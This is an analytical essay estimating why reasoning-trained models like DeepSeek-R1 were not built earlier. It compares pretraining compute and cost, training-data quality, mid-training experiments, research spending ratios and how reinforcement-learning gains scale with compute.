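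The table extends these rates backwards from the end of 2024 and prices the compute at GPT-3's and PaLM's cost per FLOP, based on rental figures of $4.3 million and $12.4 million. The results are extrapolations and depend heavily on the rate.

| Assumed progress | FLOP with mid-2020 methods | Cost at GPT-3's price | FLOP with mid-2022 methods | Cost at PaLM's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | $650 million | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | $71 million |
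| Halving every 8 months | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | $4.9 billion | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | $220 million |
| Halving every 5 months | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | $80 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | $1.0 billion |
| 6 times a year | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | $140 billion | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | $1.4 billion |
| 10 times a year | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | $1.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | $5.1 billion |

The 8-month row is the best central estimate because it measures pretraining alone. The faster rates partly reflect later training stages, which V3's base model did not have. Over several years, they also imply gains that are hard to believe. As Ho points out, a tenfold gain per year implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two models whose designs are not that different. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher rate for how quickly later models match an earlier one with less compute. Over four and a half years,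 that rate would compound to a factor of 100 million.

There are also reasons to think that even the 8-month row is too high for 2020. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains since 2012 to particular inventions. They could account for a factor of about 3,360, of which 352 came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the Transformer. GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so the remaining gains are the relevant ones:

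- A better balance between model size and amount of text gave a factor of 3.7. Researchers call this the Chinchilla rule, after a 2022 model.
- Mixtures of experts and a number of smaller changes together gave about 2.6.
- Better tokenizers may have added 1.7, and better data up to 3, but Gundlach and colleagues consider both figures highly uncertain.

The first two items multiply to about 10, and all of them to about 50. A V3-level model would then have cost between $430 million and $2.2 billion in 2020. This range could be too low, since the study stops at 2023 and misses the design changes of 2024. It also extrapolates from very small models, and the gain from the Chinchilla rule increases with scale.

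Even the lowest of these figures was impractical in 2020, at about 100 times the compute used to train GPT-3. On OpenAI's machine with about 10,000 GPUs, assuming V100s at 20% utilisation, training would have taken about two weeks for GPT-3, about four years for a V3-level model, and 45 years for a model at the central estimate.

### When the largest laboratories could have afforded it

The compute needed to train a V3-level model fell while training budgets rose. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Projecting this trend forward from GPT-3 in mid-2020 gives an estimate of when it meets the falling requirement.

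| Assumed progress | When the largest runs reach V3's level |
|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | October 2022 |
| Halving every 8 months | February 2023 |
| Halving every 5 months | July 2023 |
| 10 times a year | autumn 2023 |

The rate of progress affects the date much less than it affects the compute required. With faster progress, the model would have needed more compute in 2020, but that requirement would also have fallen faster, so the date stays around early 2023, give or take several months. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when a V3-level model would have needed 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the central rate, the same as the unconfirmed figure for GPT-4.

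Two adjustments would make the date earlier. Erdil guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories in efficiency, which would make the central date about two months earlier. A weaker base model might also have been enough. If RL could have started from one trained with only a tenth of V3's compute, the date would move to spring 2022.

On these figures, the compute needed to train the base model can explain why nobody built something like R1 in 2020 or 2021. It does not explain the year and a half between GPT-4 and o1, unless GPT-4 was a worse starting point for RL than its training compute suggests. That is possible because the rates measure general ability, whereas RL depends on how often the model solves the particular problems it trains on.

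### PaLM used almost as much compute as V3

Google used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train PaLM in 2022, and DeepSeek-V3 took only 1.3 times as much. If that amount of compute is enough to train a good base model, Google had enough two and a half years before DeepSeek did.

Supporters of the compute view can reply that Google did not have DeepSeek's methods. With mid-2022 methods, a V3-level model would have needed about 17 times PaLM's compute by the central estimate, more than Google had used for any published model. But this reply changes the claim, because V3 itself used only 1.3 times PaLM's compute. The remaining factor of about 13 comes from better algorithms and data.

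For GPT-3, compute accounts for more of the gap with DeepSeek-V3. V3 used about ten times as many FLOP, so even with all the methods of 2024, OpenAI would have had to spend around $45 million at 2020 prices to match it.

Google trained PaLM on only 1.4 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla rule recommends about 20, so the same compute would have been better used to train a model of about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used 400 tokens per active parameter. In the chess results, the gain from RL depended more on the number of tokens than on model size. If that applies here, PaLM's small amount of text was a particular handicap for RL.

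Later models confirm that total compute is a poor guide to quality. Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute as V3 but, as Erdil notes, does significantly worse on standard tests. Qwen 3 8B, which responded so well to RL in Kazakov and Javat's experiments, used about two thirds as much as PaLM. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much as GPT-3 but, according to Epoch AI, does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge.

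Compute may still have held back the methods themselves. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable improvements give small gains in small models and large gains in large ones, so a laboratory can overlook them until it has the compute to test them at scale. Ho suggests that reasoning training is similar, and would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2 even if someone had thought of it. This could explain why the idea attracted little attention in 2019. It is a weaker explanation for 2022, when Google had a model with 360 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and enough compute to train one about as good as V3, given better data and methods.

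## The case that data and know-how, not compute, made base models ready

In 2022, Google had nearly enough compute to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 and still built a weaker one. A third view is that GPT-3's compute would already have been enough in 2020 for a base model that responds well to reasoning RL, but that nobody knew what text to train it on or how long to train it.

The evidence comes from small recent models and from experiments that change the training text while adding little compute. It is strong evidence that the text matters, but weaker evidence of what a laboratory could have done in 2020, because larger models wrote or selected much of the text that works best today.

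### GPT-3's compute in a smaller model

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports 18 trillion tokens of pretraining data for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, up from 7 trillion for the previous generation. The table applies the standard estimate to five of the base models, assuming that Alibaba trained each on all 18 trillion tokens.

| Base model | Pretraining FLOP | Relative to GPT-3 | Tokens per parameter |
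|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 5.4 × 10²² | 0.2 | 36,000 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.6 × 10²³ | 0.5 | 12,000 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.0 | 6,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6 × 10²³ | 2.4 | 2,600 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 11 | 560 |

Pretraining the 3-billion-parameter model that learned to search and check its work in the TinyZero experiments took almost exactly as many FLOP as training GPT-3. GPT-3 had 58 times as many parameters but was trained on a sixtieth as much text, or 1.7 tokens per parameter.

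Even a laboratory that knew the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter would have used 1 trillion tokens to train a model with about 52 billion parameters, not 3 billion. Developers now use far more tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), developers train leading models on up to 100 times as much text as the rule recommends, partly to save compute during RL.

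R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts, at 8,000 tokens each, would take about 10²¹ FLOP on Qwen2.5 3B without a reference model, or 0.3% of the compute used to pretrain it. On GPT-3, the same rollouts would take 19% of its pretraining compute. At 5% utilisation and GPT-3's price for chips, they would cost about $57,000 on Qwen2.5 3B, compared with $3.3 million on GPT-3. A small model might learn less from the rollouts than DeepSeek-V3 did, but the laboratory could afford to try many times.

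Llama 3.1 8B barely improved in Kazakov and Javat's RL experiments, even though it had trained on nearly 2,000 tokens per parameter. Long training isn't enough by itself, so the content of the training text must matter too.

### RL after 4 billion tokens of pretraining

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early in pretraining RL can start to work. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and ran RL on versions saved along the way. The text came from a collection that the Allen Institute for AI assembled for its Olmo 2 models. About 60% was selected web text and similar material, and 20% was mathematics. The rest included Wikipedia, scientific papers and questions from the website StackExchange.

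They compared three ways of training each saved version: RL alone, fine-tuning on worked solutions, and fine-tuning followed by RL. The RL used GRPO with 32 rollouts per problem and gave a reward for correct final answers and a small one for the right format.

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the model's pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, direct RL did about as well on pass@1 as fine-tuning followed by RL, even though the model had not been trained on any worked solutions outside its pretraining text.

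Pretraining on the first 4 billion tokens took about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/13,000 of GPT-3's training compute. RL probably took more. If the training set held 80,000 distinct questions and the answers averaged an assumed 200 tokens, ten passes with 32 rollouts per question would have taken about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The two stages together would have taken less than a thousandth of GPT-3's compute.

The 18% is a favourable result, however, because Bansal and colleagues report the runs that worked. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, whether a run improved depended on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run. In the failed run they illustrate, the model learned little beyond the answer format, and its pass@32 got worse. Its training reward looked almost the same as in the successful run, so a researcher could not have spotted the failure from that curve. A laboratory that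 tried RL once on an early model could easily have concluded that the idea didn't work.

GSM8K is also an easy test by the standards of reasoning models, and 18% is less than a third of what PaLM scored without any RL. The experiment therefore shows that RL can begin to improve a model that has had very little pretraining, but not that the resulting model is useful for reasoning.

Direct RL raised pass@32 along with pass@1, which weakens the claim that RL can only bring out what a base model already does. When fine-tuning came first, RL still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, as in Yue and colleagues' results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a model explores less when it has already seen solutions to the same questions. However, they allowed at most 32 attempts per problem, while Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024, so the results don't fully settle the question.

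### More mathematics against a larger model

Direct RL was less successful on the harder MATH problems. It still improved the model, but a gap to fine-tuning followed by RL remained throughout pretraining. Bansal and colleagues tried two ways to close it, each of which meant pretraining a new model:

| Change | Pretraining FLOP | Effect on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None: 1 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | RL helps, but less than fine-tuning followed by RL |
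| Four times as many parameters, same text | 1.2 × 10²¹ | higher scores before and after RL, but no larger gain from RL |
| Same size, 10 billion more tokens, mostly mathematics | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | a substantially larger gain from RL |

The FLOP figures are standard estimates. Adding the extra text increased pretraining compute by 20% and improved RL results more than quadrupling pretraining compute did. More RL compute did not make up for leaving the text out either. In a separate experiment on GSM8K-style problems, 5 and 64 rollouts per problem led to similar final accuracy, but using 5 took fewer FLOP, especially on hard problems.

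This is the most direct evidence for the data view, because the experimenters controlled both the text and the model's size. But at least 1.1 billion of the added tokens closely resembled the test. They were worked solutions to MATH-style problems, written as conversations or programs. The gain may therefore depend partly on practice with this type of question, and a different test might have favoured the larger model.

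The models were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and their base training text contained more mathematics than an ordinary web collection. Bansal and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

### How little relevant text RL needs

When a model is trained on ordinary text, it is hard to tell which skills it has already seen. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all their training text. A program created a network of quantities that depend on one another and turned it into a word problem about, for example, zoo animals or schoolteachers. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was right, which excluded lucky guesses.

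They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of these problems. In one experiment, the pretraining data included problems of every difficulty in one setting, but only the simplest two-operation problems in a second. RL then used both settings equally, with problems of up to 20 operations.

RL failed to carry the skill over to the second setting when that setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining text, but succeeded even on the hardest problems when it made up 1%. The model didn't need to see complex examples in the second setting during pretraining, because RL could build them up from simple ones.

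A second experiment varied the difficulty of the RL problems. The base model had seen problems with up to 10 operations in pretraining. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on hard problems. On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but left pass@128 unchanged. Zhang and colleagues think other researchers disagree about whether RL creates new abilities because they test it on problems that pretraining covers to very different degrees.

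If the 1% threshold held for real text, 3 billion relevant tokens would have been enough in a corpus of GPT-3's size. The threshold probably doesn't carry over exactly, because natural mathematics involves many more skills than these problems do, and a larger model may learn from rarer examples. Still, it makes the data view more plausible for 2020, since a base model from then might have lacked only a small amount of the right material.

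### Training between pretraining and RL

A laboratory whose base model is unsuited to RL can add mid-training instead of starting again. This stage continues next-token prediction on a narrower selection of text before RL begins.

Zhang and colleagues compared mid-training with RL at equal compute. They counted an RL token as five thirds of a mid-training token, the same as the ratio of 10 FLOP to 6 for RL with a reference model. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations. On problems harder than any in training, combining the two did 10.8% better than RL alone. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, pass@1 was highest when mid-training took 80% of the budget. A laboratory would therefore do better to use part of its RL compute to prepare the base model.

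In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried mid-training on a real model that responds badly to RL. They first trained Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B with the same RL on mathematics problems. Qwen's correct answers grew steadily longer and its scores rose substantially. Llama typically wrote a final answer at once and then repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Its scores rose only slightly, except on GSM8K, where they fell.

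Before building their final models, Wang and colleagues compared different texts by mid-training Llama on 20 billion tokens of each and then applying RL. MegaMath-Web-Pro, a collection of mathematical web pages, led to large gains. FineMath-4plus, another such collection, led to very small ones, and Llama still repeated itself. These runs used equal compute, so the difference in results came from the choice of text.

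Adding long worked solutions with self-correction helped further but made RL unstable. Answers suddenly grew to the maximum length, and accuracy dropped. Wang and colleagues fixed this with a more explicit prompt and by raising the length limit in stages, from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. A laboratory in 2020 would have had to work out practical details like these for itself.

Training for the final models used 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then 20 billion tokens with more questions and answers. The table gives the scores before any RL for the 3-billion-parameter model in the version with long worked solutions.

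| Stage | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.2 3B | 30.5% | 7.4% |
| After 200 billion tokens | 56.0% | 22.4% |
| After a further 20 billion | 56.1% | 25.8% |

After RL, this version performed about as well as Qwen2.5 3B. By the standard estimate, the mid-training took 4.0 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1.3% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. This small amount of extra training removed most of a difference that had looked like a fixed property of the Llama family. The result also suggests that Kazakov and Javat's Llama model did badly because of its training data rather than a lack of compute, although Wang and colleagues ran RL only on smaller models.

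### How much better text saves

These experiments concern mathematics, but Patel and Han measured the value of better text more generally. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They then trained models using different combinations of recipe and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

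Better text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44. Gundlach and colleagues had credited data with a factor of at most 3, which suggests that earlier estimates may have given data too little weight.

If the factor of 12 applied to GPT-3, training it with the same compute on 2025 text would be equivalent to using 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 2019 text, one and a half times what PaLM used. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest runs in the experiment used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 30,000 times less than GPT-3. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. The 2019 collection also had only about 9 billion tokens, and GPT-3's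 text was larger and more varied.

They also warn against concluding that work on models mattered less. Much of it made larger runs possible by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and that benefit does not show up in small-scale measures of efficiency.

### Text that larger models wrote

The compute figures for recent small models leave out the compute used to generate training text. Developers increasingly train one language model on text that another has written or rewritten. *BeyondWeb* (2025) distinguishes between having a model write new text and having it rephrase existing web pages, which takes less compute and covers more subjects. It also reports that research organisations now put substantial compute into generating such text.

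For Qwen2.5, Alibaba used two 72-billion-parameter models from the previous generation to generate text about mathematics, code and general knowledge. It also used earlier models to classify text so it could balance the subjects. Generating a token with a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, eight times as much as training a 3-billion-parameter model on it. If these models generated an eighth of the 18 trillion training tokens, that would have taken as much compute as pretraining Qwen2.5 3B. Pretraining one 72-billion-parameter model on the previous generation's 7 trillion tokens took another 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times GPT-3's total.

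The company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of training text for the models in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), of which about 6.5 trillion were rephrased web text. The largest of these models trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. Assuming the model that generated the text had about 20 billion parameters, producing the 8 trillion tokens would take about as many FLOP as GPT-3's pretraining, not counting the compute needed to process the original pages.

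The same problem affects the mid-training experiments. Wang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B grade millions of web pages for their usefulness in studying mathematics, trained a simple filter on a sample of the grades, and then had Llama rewrite the pages that passed. Generating the resulting 73.8 billion tokens took about 1.0 × 10²² FLOP, two and a half times as much as mid-training the 3-billion-parameter model. That figure excludes the compute Meta used to train the 70-billion-parameter model, which was about 20 times GPT-3's.

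The version of Llama that caught up with Qwen was also trained on reasoning distilled from DeepSeek's models, which made up 30% of the text in its last stage of mid-training. No laboratory could have obtained such text before reasoning models existed. A version trained without it did only slightly worse after RL, mainly on the hardest tests, so the distilled reasoning explains only a small part of the improvement. But that version still relied on the rewritten web pages.

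About 1.7 billion tokens of the extra text in Bansal and colleagues' experiment came from a reproduction of Wang and colleagues' rewritten collection. The experiment's strongest result, that more mathematical text helps RL more than a larger model does, therefore also depends partly on text rewritten by larger models.

This objection weakens the claim that GPT-3's compute was enough, but doesn't refute it. A developer can generate the text once and use it to train many models. Older methods, such as filtering web pages with rules, using textbooks, or hiring people to write solutions, could also supply some of what the large models contributed. Patel and Han found a large gain from collections made mainly by scraping and filtering the web, and did not study AI-written text.

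A more direct test would be to pretrain a small model for a long time on text from before 2021, selected without help from a modern model, and then run reasoning RL on it. None of these experiments did that, so the largest uncertainty in this argument is still how much compute went into generating and selecting recent training text.

### What OpenAI's pretraining record adds

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of its base models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code. These figures might help separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

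*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Losses alone can't separate the effect of better data and methods from the effect of larger runs. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then did so while also applying two years of accumulated research. The acceleration therefore isn't clear evidence for either the compute view or the data view.

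The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. By this measure, OpenAI already had a base model in early 2023 that was about as good as the one behind its reasoning models of late 2025, so the delay in building those models was not due to the need for a much lower pretraining loss.

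OpenAI's sample for this measurement is small, and the company changed its tokenizer after GPT-4, which may distort the comparison. Loss on code also may not reflect changes that matter for RL, such as more worked mathematics in the training text. If so, GPT-4's data could have made it a worse starting point than its loss suggests.

### Finding out what to train on

Laboratories acquire know-how by running experiments, which take compute. One of Wang and colleagues' tests with 20 billion tokens of mid-training used about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP before RL, or a thousandth of the compute for GPT-3's pretraining. OpenAI could have run dozens of such tests in 2020, at least on a model of that size. Patel and Han's runs were smaller still, so experiments can show some of the value of better text with very little compute.

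Gundlach and colleagues found that other improvements help mainly in large runs, which makes them harder to find with small experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that some even do harm in small runs. In an illustration with invented numbers, a mixture of experts makes a run 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. This difficulty applies more clearly to model design than to the choice of training text, where the risk is instead that a gain in small models shrinks in large ones.

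Laboratories in 2020 also lacked a good way to judge which training text would prepare a model for RL. Wang and colleagues saved versions of Llama after 20, 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training. The last two scored about the same on ordinary base-model tests, so the final 30 billion tokens seemed to add nothing, but the 100-billion-token version was better after RL. Bansal and colleagues found that a base model's pass@k roughly predicts its score after RL, but a developer who wasn't already planning to run RL would have no reason to choose data that way. OpenAI could have paid to compare versions after RL in 2020, but it would first have had to suspect that reasoning RL was worth trying.

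## The case that cost did bind, once experiments and scale are counted

DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI had shown with o1 that reasoning RL worked. A laboratory in 2021 would have had to find the method by experiment, and R1's $294,000 cost doesn't include the cost of that work.

A fourth view is that laboratories could have paid for the final run but not for the experiments that led to it. Its supporters can add that R1 used far less RL than the strongest reasoning models that followed. The first argument is plausible, but the cost of those experiments is hard to measure. The second is sound for 2025 and 2026 but has little bearing on 2021, because RL produced its largest gains per dollar at the start.

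### What laboratories spend on research

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

To see whether other companies follow this pattern, Denain and Wu used the filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated the cost of the final runs from FLOP counts, assuming $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, and matched each period of spending with the models released up to a quarter later. The last column of the table is calculated from the shares they estimated.

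| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total spending per dollar of final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model, the share falls to about 12%. That figure is somewhat too low, because the total still includes the research behind the video model.

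A company that can copy the leaders should need fewer experiments, and so spend a larger share of its money on final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. The ratios also come from companies that were mostly improving known methods. A laboratory looking for a new method might have needed many more failed attempts for each success.

### The price of a search in 2021

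The next table multiplies three prices for a successful run by these ratios: the cost DeepSeek reported for R1, the cost of the same project on A100s ($0.55 to $1.1 million), and the cost of R1-Zero's rollouts on GPT-3 ($3.3 million). The last row is a deliberately pessimistic guess for a method that nobody had tried.

| Total spending relative to the final run | R1 as billed | R1 on A100s | R1-Zero's rollouts on GPT-3 |
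|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 times (MiniMax) | $1.3 million | $2.4–4.9 million | $15 million |
| 8.1 times (Z.ai) | $2.4 million | $4.5–8.9 million | $27 million |
| 10.4 times (OpenAI) | $3.1 million | $5.7–11 million | $34 million |
| 100 times (guess) | $29 million | $55–110 million | $330 million |

OpenAI hasn't published its budget for 2021. The closest figure is a leaked total of over $400 million for compute and data in 2022. If we assume OpenAI had $100 million in 2021, a search at its own later ratio would have taken 6% to 11% of that budget at the A100 prices and about a third at the GPT-3 price. At the hundredfold ratio, the search would have taken at least half the budget at the A100 prices and more than the whole budget at the GPT-3 price.

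The hundredfold row is probably too pessimistic, because it is based on failures costing as much as a hundred full-sized runs. Researchers usually make their mistakes on smaller models. A full-length run on the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 would have cost about $240,000, so 5% of the assumed budget would have paid for about 20 such runs.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives a rare public total for the compute used in research on RL itself. The team used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to compare ways of running RL, and their largest single run took 100,000. The whole study therefore used at least four times as much compute as its largest run, about the same ratio as MiniMax's.

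By Nvidia's specifications, each GB200 processor has about eight times the arithmetic speed of an A100 and four times its memory speed. At those ratios, the study would have taken 1.6 to 3.2 million A100-hours and cost $3.7 to $7.3 million at the rental price used for Llama 2. Meta pretrained the entire Llama 2 family with 3.3 million A100-hours. Research on RL can therefore cost as much as pretraining a major model of 2023, even when it starts from published methods.

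Some problems appear only in long runs. Khatri and colleagues kept their first comparisons to between 3,500 and 4,000 GPU-hours because some designs became unstable beyond that. Reaching that point on A100s would have cost a laboratory roughly $32,000 to $73,000 per test. A laboratory could easily have afforded one such test in 2021, but it would have needed many if it didn't know what it was looking for.

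The method apparently did not depend on getting all these details right. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached about the same accuracy, though some took longer. DeepSeek had also trained R1 before this study, with a recipe that did worse than ScaleRL in Khatri and colleagues' comparison, so a first success did not require finding the best recipe.

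### How accuracy rose with RL compute in o1 and o3

OpenAI's launch material for o1 included a chart of accuracy on AIME problems against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The points lie close to a straight line. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reads the chart as showing that accuracy rises from about 33% to 66% when training compute increases a hundredfold. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis at first, but a later version gives relative figures that confirm the factor of 100.

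In April 2025, OpenAI extended the chart to o3, which it trained with ten times as much compute as o1. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as compute increased 10,000-fold, with o1 covering the first three tenfold increases and o3 the last.

The presenters didn't explain which compute the chart measured. Josh You of Epoch AI thinks it was almost certainly RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25%. If the axis measured all training compute, that version would have had hardly any pretraining, and such a model probably couldn't have solved competition problems that leading models struggled with until late 2024. OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 on base models that were far from fully pretrained.

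The next table divides the rise evenly among the four tenfold steps. The scores in the middle rows come from this calculation, not from individual points on the chart.

| RL compute, relative to o3 | Approximate AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 26% |
| 1/1,000 | 42% |
| 1/100 | 57% |
| 1/10 | 73% |
| 1 | 88% |

A lab that stopped at 1% of o3's RL compute would have got half the improvement, and the last 15 points took 90% of the compute.

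These are relative amounts, and OpenAI has not disclosed the absolute ones. Ord uses an example in which o1's RL took 1% as much compute as pretraining and o3's took 10%. For a base model pretrained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that would be 10²³ FLOP for o1 and 10²⁴ for o3. The table shows what several possible amounts would cost on A100s, assuming 5% utilisation and $2.29 an hour.

| RL compute | A100-hours | Cost |
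|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (about R1-Zero's) | 180,000 | $0.4 million |
| 10²³ FLOP | 1.8 million | $4.1 million |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18 million | $41 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 180 million | $410 million |

In Ord's example, the RL for o1 would have cost about as much as GPT-3's pretraining, an amount OpenAI could have paid in 2021. The RL for o3 would have cost around half as much as GPT-4's pretraining. At R1-Zero's utilisation of about 2%, every cost in the table would be two and a half times higher.

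Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that raising RL spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He also expected companies to raise their spending quickly to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

Josh You points out that the two smaller figures may not describe any particular model, and that Amodei could only guess what other companies spent. But Amodei knew Anthropic's results. His remark is evidence that cost limited the later models but not the first ones.

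### Why more RL eventually stops helping

Accuracy can't keep rising in a straight line, because it can't exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues therefore fitted an S-shaped curve to their runs:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)ᴮ)

R is the pass rate after RL compute C, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the pass rate climbs.

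For ScaleRL, the fitted B was about 2. At that value, a run makes about 10% of its possible gain by a third of C_mid, about 90% by three times C_mid, and 99% by ten times C_mid. Further compute adds almost nothing unless the developer raises the ceiling.

The main experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using 48 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 problems to measure progress. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it correctly predicted performance over the next 50,000. From three repeats of a shorter run, they estimated a margin of error of about 0.02 on the curve's ceiling.

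Several changes raised the ceiling. Computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe. Allowing longer rollouts slowed the run at first but led to a higher final score. A larger model, a mixture of experts from Meta's Llama 4 family, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute.

Some methods that looked better in short runs turned out worse in long ones, so short experiments could have misled a laboratory in 2021. But the first half of a run was enough to predict the second, so the laboratory wouldn't have had to finish every experiment. The curves also leave out the start of training, which matters most for a first attempt. Khatri and colleagues began their fits only after about 1,500 GPU-hours, because including earlier results made the fits less stable.

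### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

Ord compares two ways of improving a reasoning model: more RL during training, and longer reasoning each time someone uses it. The second panel of OpenAI's launch chart for o1 shows that a hundredfold increase in compute for longer reasoning raises AIME accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%. Ord finds a similar slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for several OpenAI models on a set of visual puzzles.

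The line for RL is half as steep, so raising accuracy from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times as much compute, not 100 times. Ord checks this by comparing o1 with o3. Ten times as much RL should help about as much as three times as many reasoning tokens, and o1 did need about three times as many tokens to match o3.

Earlier research suggests that a hundredfold increase in pretraining, about the step from one GPT generation to the next, helps as much as a thousandfold increase in reasoning length. Ord combines this with the difference in slopes and concludes that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to give the same benefit.

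One likely reason is that RL gives the model little information. In pretraining, the model can learn from every token, but in reasoning RL it may get a single right-or-wrong verdict after thousands of tokens. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. Rollouts that get longer during training may add to the problem. If their length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundred times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps.

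Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this argument but questions the 10,000-fold figure, which depends on slopes read from a few points on charts with missing numbers. The slope also changes with the algorithm. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice as steep as that of DeepSeek's GRPO. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the training cost. Epoch AI adds that RL lets models do some tasks that they could not have done before with any amount of extra reasoning.

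The curve from Khatri and colleagues makes the 10,000-fold figure look even less like a general rule. With B at 2, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only four times as much compute, whereas a 10,000-fold increase would correspond to a B of about 0.3. The comparison is loose because their curve is for a small model tested on problems similar to its training set, while OpenAI's is for much larger models tested on a separate competition. Still, it suggests that the compute needed for further progress depends heavily on the method and the test.

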